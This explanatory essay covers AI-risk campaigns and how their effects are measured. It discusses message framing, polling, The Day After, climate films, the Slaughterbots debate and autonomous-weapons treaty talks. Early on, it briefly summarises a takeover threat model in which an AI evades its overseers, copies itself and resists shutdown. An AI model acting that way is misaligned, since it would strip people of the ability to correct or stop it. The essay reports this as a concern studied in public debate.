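# Films, media and famous voices in campaigns about AI risk

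## How campaigns shape what people think about a risk

Campaigns about AI risk try to persuade the public, and through the public its government, that artificial intelligence could do serious harm. Most of the groups behind them are nonprofits. They use films, news coverage, books and open letters signed by famous people, and lately they have also paid online influencers. AI companies and their political allies have started paying people to speak for them too.

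Many of these campaigns centre on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts the fears into two broad paths. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for example to make biological or chemical agents. Or they could lose control of the AI, which might evade its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down, perhaps after AI systems had improved their successors faster than anyone could follow. Campaigners use the term "existential risk" for the risk of the worst outcomes, in which AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from humanity. Present harms, such as job loss, fraud, bias and damage to children, come from AI already in use. Campaigns about extinction have no victims to put on camera, as campaigns about present harms do, so they have to ask the audience to follow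 an argument about something that has never happened.

Experts disagree widely about existential risk. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* drew a similar conclusion in autumn 2025 from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers.

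Worry within the field has since become more visible. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But researchers can want a slower pace without expecting extinction. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about the risks of self-improving AI, its timing and whether a runaway process is possible.

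### The main campaign groups

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants to steer powerful technologies, biotechnology as well as AI, away from what the Future of Life Institute's *Our mission* calls "extreme large-scale risks".
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, does safety research, helps train new researchers and argues for safety standards.
- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and briefs legislators, journalists and creators to that end.
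- The Center for Humane Technology began in 2018 with social media and now covers AI too; the Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* traces the harm in both to the incentives of the companies.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, started in 2000 with the goal of speeding up smarter-than-human AI, and now wants all AI development to stop until somebody knows how to make such systems safe.
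- The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, studies public opinion and, according to Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, uses media and data to create urgency about AI.

### Four things a campaign can change

"Raising awareness" is the usual phrase for what these groups do, and it covers at least four separate effects.

Awareness, in the strict sense, means having heard of the danger, while belief here means how likely people think the harm is. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post had more than 110 million views. Many people heard of the danger that week, but the view count doesn't show how many believed it.

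Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, which is different from how they answer when a pollster asks about it. People can also act on an issue by signing a petition, calling a legislator, or choosing a candidate because of it. These actions vary a lot in how much people give up to take them. Signing a petition takes a minute, whereas someone who chooses a candidate because of AI cannot use the same vote to choose one because of rent or schools.

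A campaign can raise people's estimate of a risk without raising its salience, meaning how high they rank it among other problems. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe in their lifetime, and then asks which of ten problems matters most to them. The average estimate is 10%, and 30 people choose AI as their top problem. After a campaign, half of the 1,000 raise their estimate from 10% to 30% and the other half do not change theirs, so the average doubles to 20%. But the people who changed their minds still have bills to pay and a parent waiting for an operation, and they still put those first, so the number choosing AI stays at 30, or 3%. The reverse can also happen, since a week of alarming headlines may push AI up the list without changing anybody's estimate of the odds.

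Surveys from 2025 showed a gap between people's concern about AI and the priority they gave it, though this gap can't be attributed to any one campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries that June, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, argue that the ranking is what matters in politics, because when voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions settle the policy among themselves.

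People may not act on a risk even when it is highly salient to them. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as an issue to raise with a politician. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

### Framing, messenger, fear and efficacy

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to present first, and so what the audience judges it by. For example, a law might require companies to test a chatbot before releasing it. If a campaigner introduces the law as a way to protect teenagers, listeners will ask whether it makes children safer. If the campaigner introduces it as a guard against extinction, they will ask whether extinction is plausible, which is harder to discuss.

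Survey questions also frame a risk. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half answered 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. In his view, asking for a probability already promotes the idea that a threat exists.

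Who delivers a warning can affect how people receive it. Coxon's post was already spreading when Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led safety work there, publicly agreed with it. Axios described the warning as far more explosive after that. The argument was the same, but a senior insider had vouched for it. His position also gave people a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and some readers saw his remarks as an attempt to use fear as marketing. Famous people likewise bring an audience and some trust, along with that audience's suspicions about their motives or knowledge.

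A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. Its success depends partly on efficacy, the audience's belief that some action would reduce the threat and that they can take it. Frightened people who see nothing they can do may stop listening. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive whether or not they think they can act.

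MIRI's advertising campaign of November 2026 prompted an argument about whether an emotional advertisement also needs to explain the risk. It took place on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) had no objection to an emotional appeal, but complained that the video stirs up feeling about human extinction and then asks viewers to help stop superintelligence without explaining what superintelligence is or why it would lead to extinction. A viewer who comes away convinced that extinction is bad has learned nothing. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill. Which of them is right depends on what the audience already knew, and neither offered data on that.

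### How people measure the effects

View counts are the easiest figures to get, and they are useful for comparing the reach of different channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video that ControlAI paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million. This is strong evidence that creators can supply an audience the group could not find by itself, but it doesn't show what that audience thought. One person can also account for several views, and a viewer can stop watching long before the argument ends. Subscriber totals are even weaker evidence. ControlAI (2026) lists 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, but a subscriber may not have watched any of the videos.

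Counts of actions come closer to measuring what campaigners want. ControlAI reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to legislators. The number of people matters more than the number of messages, since the average participant sent about five. The figures also don't show who these people were. ControlAI sends requests to act to the more than 200,000 readers of its newsletter, and some of those who wrote to a legislator may have made up their minds long before they saw a video.

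Selection affects nearly every claim about what a film or video achieved, because people who choose to watch may already differ from those who don't. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults where a cinema shows a documentary about AI danger. Of the 100 people who go, 60 already worry about AI. Of the 900 who stay at home, 270 do, which is 30%. The film persuades five more of its viewers to worry. A researcher who surveys the town the next morning finds worry at 65% among viewers and 30% among everyone else, and might credit the film with the full difference of 35 percentage points. The film actually raised worry by five percentage points among its viewers, and from 33% to 33.5% across the whole town.

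Real audiences can be just as unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event about AI risk at Harvard University put the probability of extinction or severe loss of human power at 50.5% on average before the event. Researchers who answered a very similar question in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Differences between the surveys explain some of the gap. The wording was slightly different, the Harvard audience chose from ranges while the researchers typed a number, and AI advanced for more than two years in between. Still, an audience that starts at 50% is a poor guide to how a general audience would respond. Expert surveys also have a selection problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, while others, including Dietterich, declined after reading the questions.

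In a pre/post survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after an event, usually with no comparison group. Comparing each viewer with their earlier self deals with part of the selection problem. In the imaginary town, this method would have detected the five points. But it cannot separate the film's effect from the effects of other events between the two surveys. Surveying filmgoers at the start of September 2026 and again two weeks later, for example, would also have captured any effect of Coxon's post, which appeared in between. People who have just watched a film can also guess what answer the organisers hope for, and a questionnaire handed out at the exit cannot measure what they will think over the following month.

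Survey experiments are the best of these tools for showing cause. Researchers randomly assign people to different messages, or to no message, and compare their answers. In a large enough sample, random assignment makes the groups much alike at the start, so a difference afterwards is very probably due to the message. But the setting is artificial. Participants read or watch because they are paid to, no opponent responds, and most would never have clicked on the video at home. An experiment can therefore show that a message persuades those who receive it, but may leave open whether anyone will choose to receive it or whether the effect lasts.

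In MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them this way on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person went through 15 rounds of four messages, so they saw each message about three times. The forced choice is useful because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give high marks to nearly everything. But MaxDiff only ranks messages within the set, so the winner may still be weak, and adding or removing messages can change which one wins. It also doesn't measure opinion before and after, so it cannot show that anybody changed their mind. And when people pick the message most likely to make them sign a petition, they are predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly.

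Campaigns also use dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they react to each line of a speech or advertisement as they hear it. These tests are useful for editing because writers can see the sentence at which reactions worsened. But the groups are small, and a line that people enjoy hearing may not persuade them.

Poll trends, finally, are the only one of these measures that covers a whole country over time. If a pollster asks a fresh national sample the same question every few months, the results show whether opinion moved, but not why, because films, layoffs, scandals and new products all arrive together. The wording of the question also has to stay the same. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which the share of American adults who thought AI was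 moving too fast, or should slow down, ranged from 55% to 77%. Someone who took the lowest figure as "before" and the highest as "after" could report a 22-point swing even if opinion had not changed.

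## The Day After and later issue films

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast The Day After, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. It has become the standard example of a film that changed how a country thought about a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues put it first in their list of films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public, and say it was "successful in affecting public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons". Researchers studied the film closely at the time, and their results support the claim that it raised the issue's salience much better than the claim that it affected opinion and policy.

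### The broadcast

*‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception, traces the idea for The Day After to an ABC executive, Brandon Stoddard, after he saw The China Syndrome, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. No campaign group made the film, and Stoddard called the project apolitical. He wanted to show what would happen to "ordinary Americans", so the story follows a farming family, a doctor and some airmen, and doesn't show the war rooms. The film-makers refused help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. They also dropped a reference to American Pershing missiles in Europe.

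The director, Nicholas Meyer, was less careful about neutrality. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had been saying that people could survive a nuclear war, and one suggested sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt. Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". His film relies on dread and on grief for likeable characters. In its last scene the doctor, dying of radiation sickness, weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him.

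The film drew 46% of all homes with a television (its rating) and 62% of homes that had a set on (its share). Estimates of the total audience vary, and *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at more than 80 million. Much of the audience came for the controversy. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, got hold of advance copies and spent months preparing viewing parties, discussion guides and a manual for local speakers. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives who had not seen the film attacked it as propaganda, which gave it more publicity. Overpeck reports that the final audience was tens of millions larger than expected.

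ABC also gave opponents of the freeze a chance to reply immediately after the film, in a live 90-minute edition of its discussion programme Viewpoint. The host, Ted Koppel, first interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said this had been the basis of American policy for decades. A panel followed, with the former cabinet-level officials Robert McNamara, Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and complained about making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". The studio audience asked calm, well-informed questions, and some had taken notes.

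### What Reagan took from it

The strongest claims for the film concern its effect on Reagan. In the CNN article *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, Lowry writes that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents the film as one reason Reagan reversed his rhetoric and policy.

Reagan reacted strongly to the film, writing in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed" and that he resolved to do everything possible to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. But he took the film as support for policies he already had, including deterrence. Overpeck recounts that when Reagan realised some officers on both sides thought a nuclear war could be won, he ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. He still insisted on putting Pershing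 II and Tomahawk missiles in Europe. Two days after the broadcast he said that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Overpeck concludes that it had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union returned to arms talks.

A slower effect is possible, but hard to separate from the effects of other events that autumn. In September a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. In November Soviet commanders came close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of an attack. Military History Now itself counts the film as only one of several influences, and describes Reagan as privately wanting to abolish nuclear weapons before he saw it. So the film may have strengthened a conviction he already held. If so, that is a case for getting a film in front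 of a president, and the film would have had the same effect on him without a public audience.

### What researchers measured

Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group that had campaigned around the broadcast, credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons" in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018). The best direct test of that claim is *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams et al., 1984), a national telephone survey conducted on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, nor did opposition to unilateral disarmament or beliefs about how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be.

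One answer did shift in Reagan's favour. Adams asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate. The share who refused to name either man rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. In the published version of the study, Crossen and colleagues call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader more when they feel threatened. Shultz's appearance may also have helped Reagan.

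Hardly anything besides the film could have changed opinion within a few hours, so this survey offers an unusually clean comparison. But samples of this size would often miss a shift of less than six or seven percentage points, and interviews on the same night can't detect a change of mind that takes a week of discussion with other people.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. They found substantial changes. Nuclear war became more salient, and people thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to do so. Their sense of political efficacy also fell, yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

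Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the controversy itself had an effect, which is plausible given the amount of coverage. It also means the non-viewers couldn't serve as an untouched comparison group. Other events of those weeks may also have contributed, such as the Soviet walkout from talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast.

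In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of *The Day After*, several of them unpublished. She concluded that the film's main effect was to make nuclear war more salient, and that this faded after several weeks. Repeated studies found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. Citing early reports by Schofield and Pavelchak, she also wrote that efficacy and the perceived likelihood of war had not changed, but their 1989 article describes changes in both. That conflict remains unresolved, though neither Fiske nor Schofield and Pavelchak found a rise in efficacy.

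One of the studies Fiske drew on, Feldman and Sigelman's *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), found that viewers became much more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. Less educated viewers showed the largest increases in worry and in time spent thinking about nuclear war. People who had read newspaper articles about the subject, or talked about it with others, also thought about it more. The film showed viewers what a nuclear war might look like without indicating which policy would prevent one, and their attitudes to arms control and defence spending stayed essentially the same.

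Support for the freeze also had little room to grow. Fiske puts it at 77%, spread evenly across age, income and education. The film could more plausibly have moved existing supporters to act, but there is little evidence that it did. Some viewers called a toll-free antinuclear number or contacted campaign groups, mostly to ask for information. Overpeck notes that the White House needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske found no flood of protest to the government or the networks. ABC received 1,075 calls right after the programme, 662 supporting the film and 393 negative, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*. That is about one call for every 100,000 viewers.

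The panic that psychiatrists and officials had predicted did not happen either. Hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave mood questionnaires to 37 people just before and just after they watched the film. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility rose too. Nineteen people filled in the questionnaires again three days later, and their scores had returned to near their original levels. The sample was small and highly educated, 13 participants were already active on nuclear issues, and the people who dropped out may have felt worse.

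Other political films of the period showed the same pattern. Fiske describes a study from around 1970 in which the documentary Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945 made viewers more anxious but did not change their policy preferences. In 1987 ABC broadcast Amerika, a series about a Soviet-run United States that conservatives hoped would counter The Day After. In figures published by the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 45% of Adams's sample thought military spending was too high before the series, and 42% of those who watched thought so afterwards.

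### Three studies of climate films

Researchers have used climate films to study behaviour as well as opinion. The climate film most like The Day After is The Day After Tomorrow, a 2004 Hollywood disaster film in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and starts an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, a Yale researcher, planned national surveys for before, during and after its release, and published the results as *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Three weeks after the release, 83% of people who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies*.

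If people worried about the climate were at least as likely as others to see the film, it raised its audience's concern by at most those 11 points. National opinion would have moved much less, because most adults had not seen the film. The survey, at three weeks, also came before the salience of nuclear war had faded in the studies of The Day After.

An Inconvenient Truth (2006), the documentary built around Al Gore's lecture on climate change, was a better test of persuasion because it made an explicit argument and ended with things viewers could do. The psychologist Jessica Nolan studied it in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010). She compared cinema audiences' answers before and after the film, and found that those who had just seen it knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned, and were more willing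 to cut their own emissions. A second study followed up with viewers a month later and found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. The cinema audiences had chosen to see the film, so even the first result comes from receptive viewers.

Grant Jacobsen's *The Al Gore Effect* (2011) measured the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* with purchase records rather than questionnaires. The records covered voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to fund emission cuts elsewhere. Jacobsen compared postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas farther away. In the two months after the release, purchases in the nearby areas rose by 50% relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar patterns at other times, so it is fairly likely that the film caused the difference, even though distributors send climate documentaries to places that want them.

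So a film can get people to spend their own money, which none of the surveys could show. But a 50% increase can be very small when few people buy the product. If two in every 10,000 people had been buying offsets, that increase would mean one more buyer per 10,000. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

In these climate studies, the effect is smaller on measures that require more of people. Concern and stated willingness to act rise easily, but little of the effect remains a month or a year later. Fear and anger can also push people away from politics. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a 1995 study by the psychologist Lisa Butler and colleagues of people who watched JFK, Oliver Stone's film about a conspiracy behind the Kennedy assassination. Viewers came out about twice as angry and less inclined to vote or give money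 to a campaign, which the researchers attributed to a feeling of helplessness.

In Fiske's comparison, antinuclear activists held opinions only somewhat stronger than average. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, picturing it in concrete detail, and believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. A frightening film can give viewers a concrete picture of nuclear war and make them think about it more often for a few weeks. Fiske advised campaigners to pair the fear with a step that people believe would work and feel able to take.

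### Whether nuclear war is a fair comparison

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about AI causing extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate to something without precedent. The Day After is a possible counterexample, because it succeeded as a film about nuclear annihilation. In a footnote, they reply that its 1983 audience could connect nuclear war to real memories, whereas nobody has any memory of an AI takeover. Every schoolchild had seen images of the two cities destroyed by nuclear weapons, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in Europe and Asia during the Second World War.

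When *The Day After* aired in 1983, Americans already knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. Shultz and Reagan both accepted the film's picture of a nuclear war and argued only about how to prevent one. A film about AI takeover first has to convince viewers who may doubt that a takeover could happen at all, while experts disagree about it in public.

The Day After, though, mostly did not have the success that the footnote would explain. Policy opinions did not change, despite Hiroshima. The memories of bombed cities also belonged mainly to Europeans and Asians, while the film was broadcast to Americans, whose own cities had come through the war intact.

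What Americans pictured also counts against it. When Fiske and two colleagues asked people by telephone in the early 1980s what came to mind about nuclear war, the answers held about twice as much abstract content, such as total destruction, as concrete. People mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people, while survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. In a survey in Pittsburgh, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and most did not expect to survive one. But seeing the photographs had not made the danger feel personal, and they seldom worried about it and did nothing.

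Daniel and colleagues found a small piece of evidence on the same point when they compared their viewers with students in an older experiment who had watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. The woodworking film had raised anxiety about as much as the nuclear war film did. They suggested that perhaps the accidents seemed closer to the viewers' own lives, or perhaps the scale of a nuclear war led people to deny it. Either explanation would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' general view of how people react to catastrophe, but it would put nuclear war in the same category as AI.

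Images of Hiroshima were available throughout the Cold War, but public alarm came and went. The historian Paul Boyer called his study of the years from 1963 to 1980 *From Activism to Apathy*, and the war was a fresher memory in those years than in 1983. Something other than memory must have brought the concern back. The most likely causes are the new arms build-up of the early 1980s, officials' talk of survivable nuclear war, and a movement that had put hundreds of thousands of people on the streets of New York in June 1982.

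The Day After Tomorrow is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. No one has lived through an ice age that arrives in a week, yet people who saw the film were more concerned about the climate than those who had not. If the film caused even part of that gap, an audience can respond to a disaster without precedent. It may have helped that the film connected its fantasy to ordinary weather and to a problem already in the news.

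Two other differences from 1983 may matter more for AI campaigners than the lack of a Hiroshima. The freeze movement had a demand short enough for a placard that about three-quarters of the country already supported, so a viewer who wanted to do something could find out what within a day. And the film was on free television at a time when one network could draw most of that night's viewers, including many with no interest in the subject. Meyer said he had made it for television to reach people who did not already agree with him, such as the man waiting for The Flying Nun, a 1960s comedy, to come on. A documentary such as The AI Doc depends much more on people who decide to see it.

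## Slaughterbots and the killer robots of science fiction

Viewers of The Day After already knew that nuclear weapons existed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, could not count on similar knowledge when he made Slaughterbots, a film about lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention after launch. The film came out in November 2017 and lasts just under eight minutes. Russell made it to win support for a treaty banning such weapons, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. The drones in the film do exactly what their owners want, so the danger has nothing to do with superintelligence. But like campaigners about existential risk, Russell had to contend with the picture of dangerous AI that people already have from the cinema.

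### Why Russell made a film

Russell first tried the usual methods. He addressed diplomats in Geneva in 2015, and that July he helped launch an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed. But Russell (2022) recalls that journalists kept illustrating the subject with Terminators, which led people to think that the weapons were fiction, or that the problem was a machine becoming conscious and hating humans. Officials were confused too. Russell said in an interview with Crowder (2017) that a very senior Defense Department official had told him, with a straight face, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer network that controls the Terminators.

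Russell worried that a few people could launch as many autonomous drones as they could buy because, unlike remotely piloted drones, they don't each need a pilot. He imagined a shipping container holding a million of them, each smaller than a tin of shoe polish. He considered this a weapon of mass destruction that could pick out its victims by age, sex or religion.

Stuart Russell wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*, but the production company, Space Digital, replaced most of it. The finished film opens with a chief executive on stage, launching a drone that fits in his palm. The drone recognises the face of a dummy, flies at it and blows open its skull. He says a $25 million order would buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the technologies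 already exist but people can still prevent this future. The drones are computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the executive's presentation was real.

The film premiered in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

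The film passed two million online views within six weeks, a large audience for a film about arms control but only about a fiftieth of the audience for The Day After. Russell had the impression that stills from Slaughterbots were gradually replacing pictures of the Terminator in news articles about autonomous weapons, a change he had wanted. He still refuses interviews unless the publication agrees not to use a Terminator image. Fortson, who interviewed him on those terms, found the rule "a tad ironic" from the man behind Slaughterbots.

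A sequel, Slaughterbots – if human: kill(), followed on 30 November 2021 and reached two million views in just over a week. This time the Future of Life Institute (2021) asked its readers to sign an Amnesty International petition before the next Geneva meeting, and backed the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for legally binding rules.

### Scharre's objections

The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, who had led the working group behind the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. His article appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017, and CNAS reproduced the opening in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In that opening, he granted that the film worked "great" as propaganda but thought it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban, because the polished production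 hides gaps in the logic.

Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He doubted the steps between a working drone and a worldwide series of massacres. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary that takes his side, quotes the four assumptions he found in the film:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
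- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", and gave the most attention to the second. He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

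He also thought a ban would not address the real danger. Terrorists can already turn a hobbyist's drone into a crude weapon, much as they can drive a car into a crowd, and no treaty will take hobby drones off the market. He doubted that a ban would even cover the weapons in the film, since campaigners usually objected that autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, and the film's drones are very good at telling people apart.

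### The reply

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints long extracts from their reply. Their central point was again that autonomy removes the need for a human to supervise each weapon, so a small group can launch an essentially unlimited number. They called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy".

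On mass production, they pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, which manufacturers were already producing in quantity and selling with a multi-drone launcher. In 2016 the US military had also released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets to fly as a swarm. They acknowledged that neither was the weapon in the film. The Switchblade needed a radio link to its operator, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons. The examples make Scharre's first assumption seem much more plausible, but they don't show that any government wanted to use such drones for mass killing.

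Their argument about defences was historical. Few countries have had a stronger reason to stop an air attack than Britain during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941. Yet after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. This is a good reason not to assume that a defence will arrive on time, but it doesn't address the point about chicken wire, because a bomber is much harder to stop than a drone with a few grams of explosive.

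As for terrorists, the four authors expected the drones to become cheaper than assault rifles. The Islamic State group, with an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions of them if they had been on the black market. But this assumes that states had already built the drones in huge numbers and lost control of some.

The best argument for a treaty is the number of drones such a massacre would require. Russell told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, so autonomy only becomes important at tens of thousands. Making that many requires factories, which a treaty can regulate. He said that recipes for chemical weapons are on the internet, but nobody mass-produces the weapons because a treaty bans them. If Russell is right, a ban could prevent the massacre in the film even if it didn't stop every attack with home-made drones.

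Scharre closed the exchange in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). By then someone had attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but did not expect non-state groups to carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. In a passage that CNAS (2018) reproduced, he observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react.

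Events since then have favoured Scharre on terrorism. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had considered whether an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025. According to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, the question resolved "no", but the result was close. On defences, the war in Ukraine supports both sides. According to Choussat (2026), 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, yet drones have been strategically decisive. Many defences work by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives armies a reason to build drones that need no pilot. So Scharre was right that countermeasures would work against many drones, but those countermeasures have also pushed the technology towards the weapon that Russell feared.

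The Russian ambassador's forecast has proved the least accurate. Russell points to a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, less than three years after the premiere. In April 2026 the American military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### The treaty effort in 2026

Russell told Crowder in 2017 that a ban within ten years was less likely than not. With a year left, there is no treaty, and the countries in the CCW have not agreed to negotiate one.

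The latest attempt to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

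The last night's drafting shows how the rule works. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the other phrase. Løvold edits a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the official outcome matches his account. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", while Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about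 the issue "for the 14th year".

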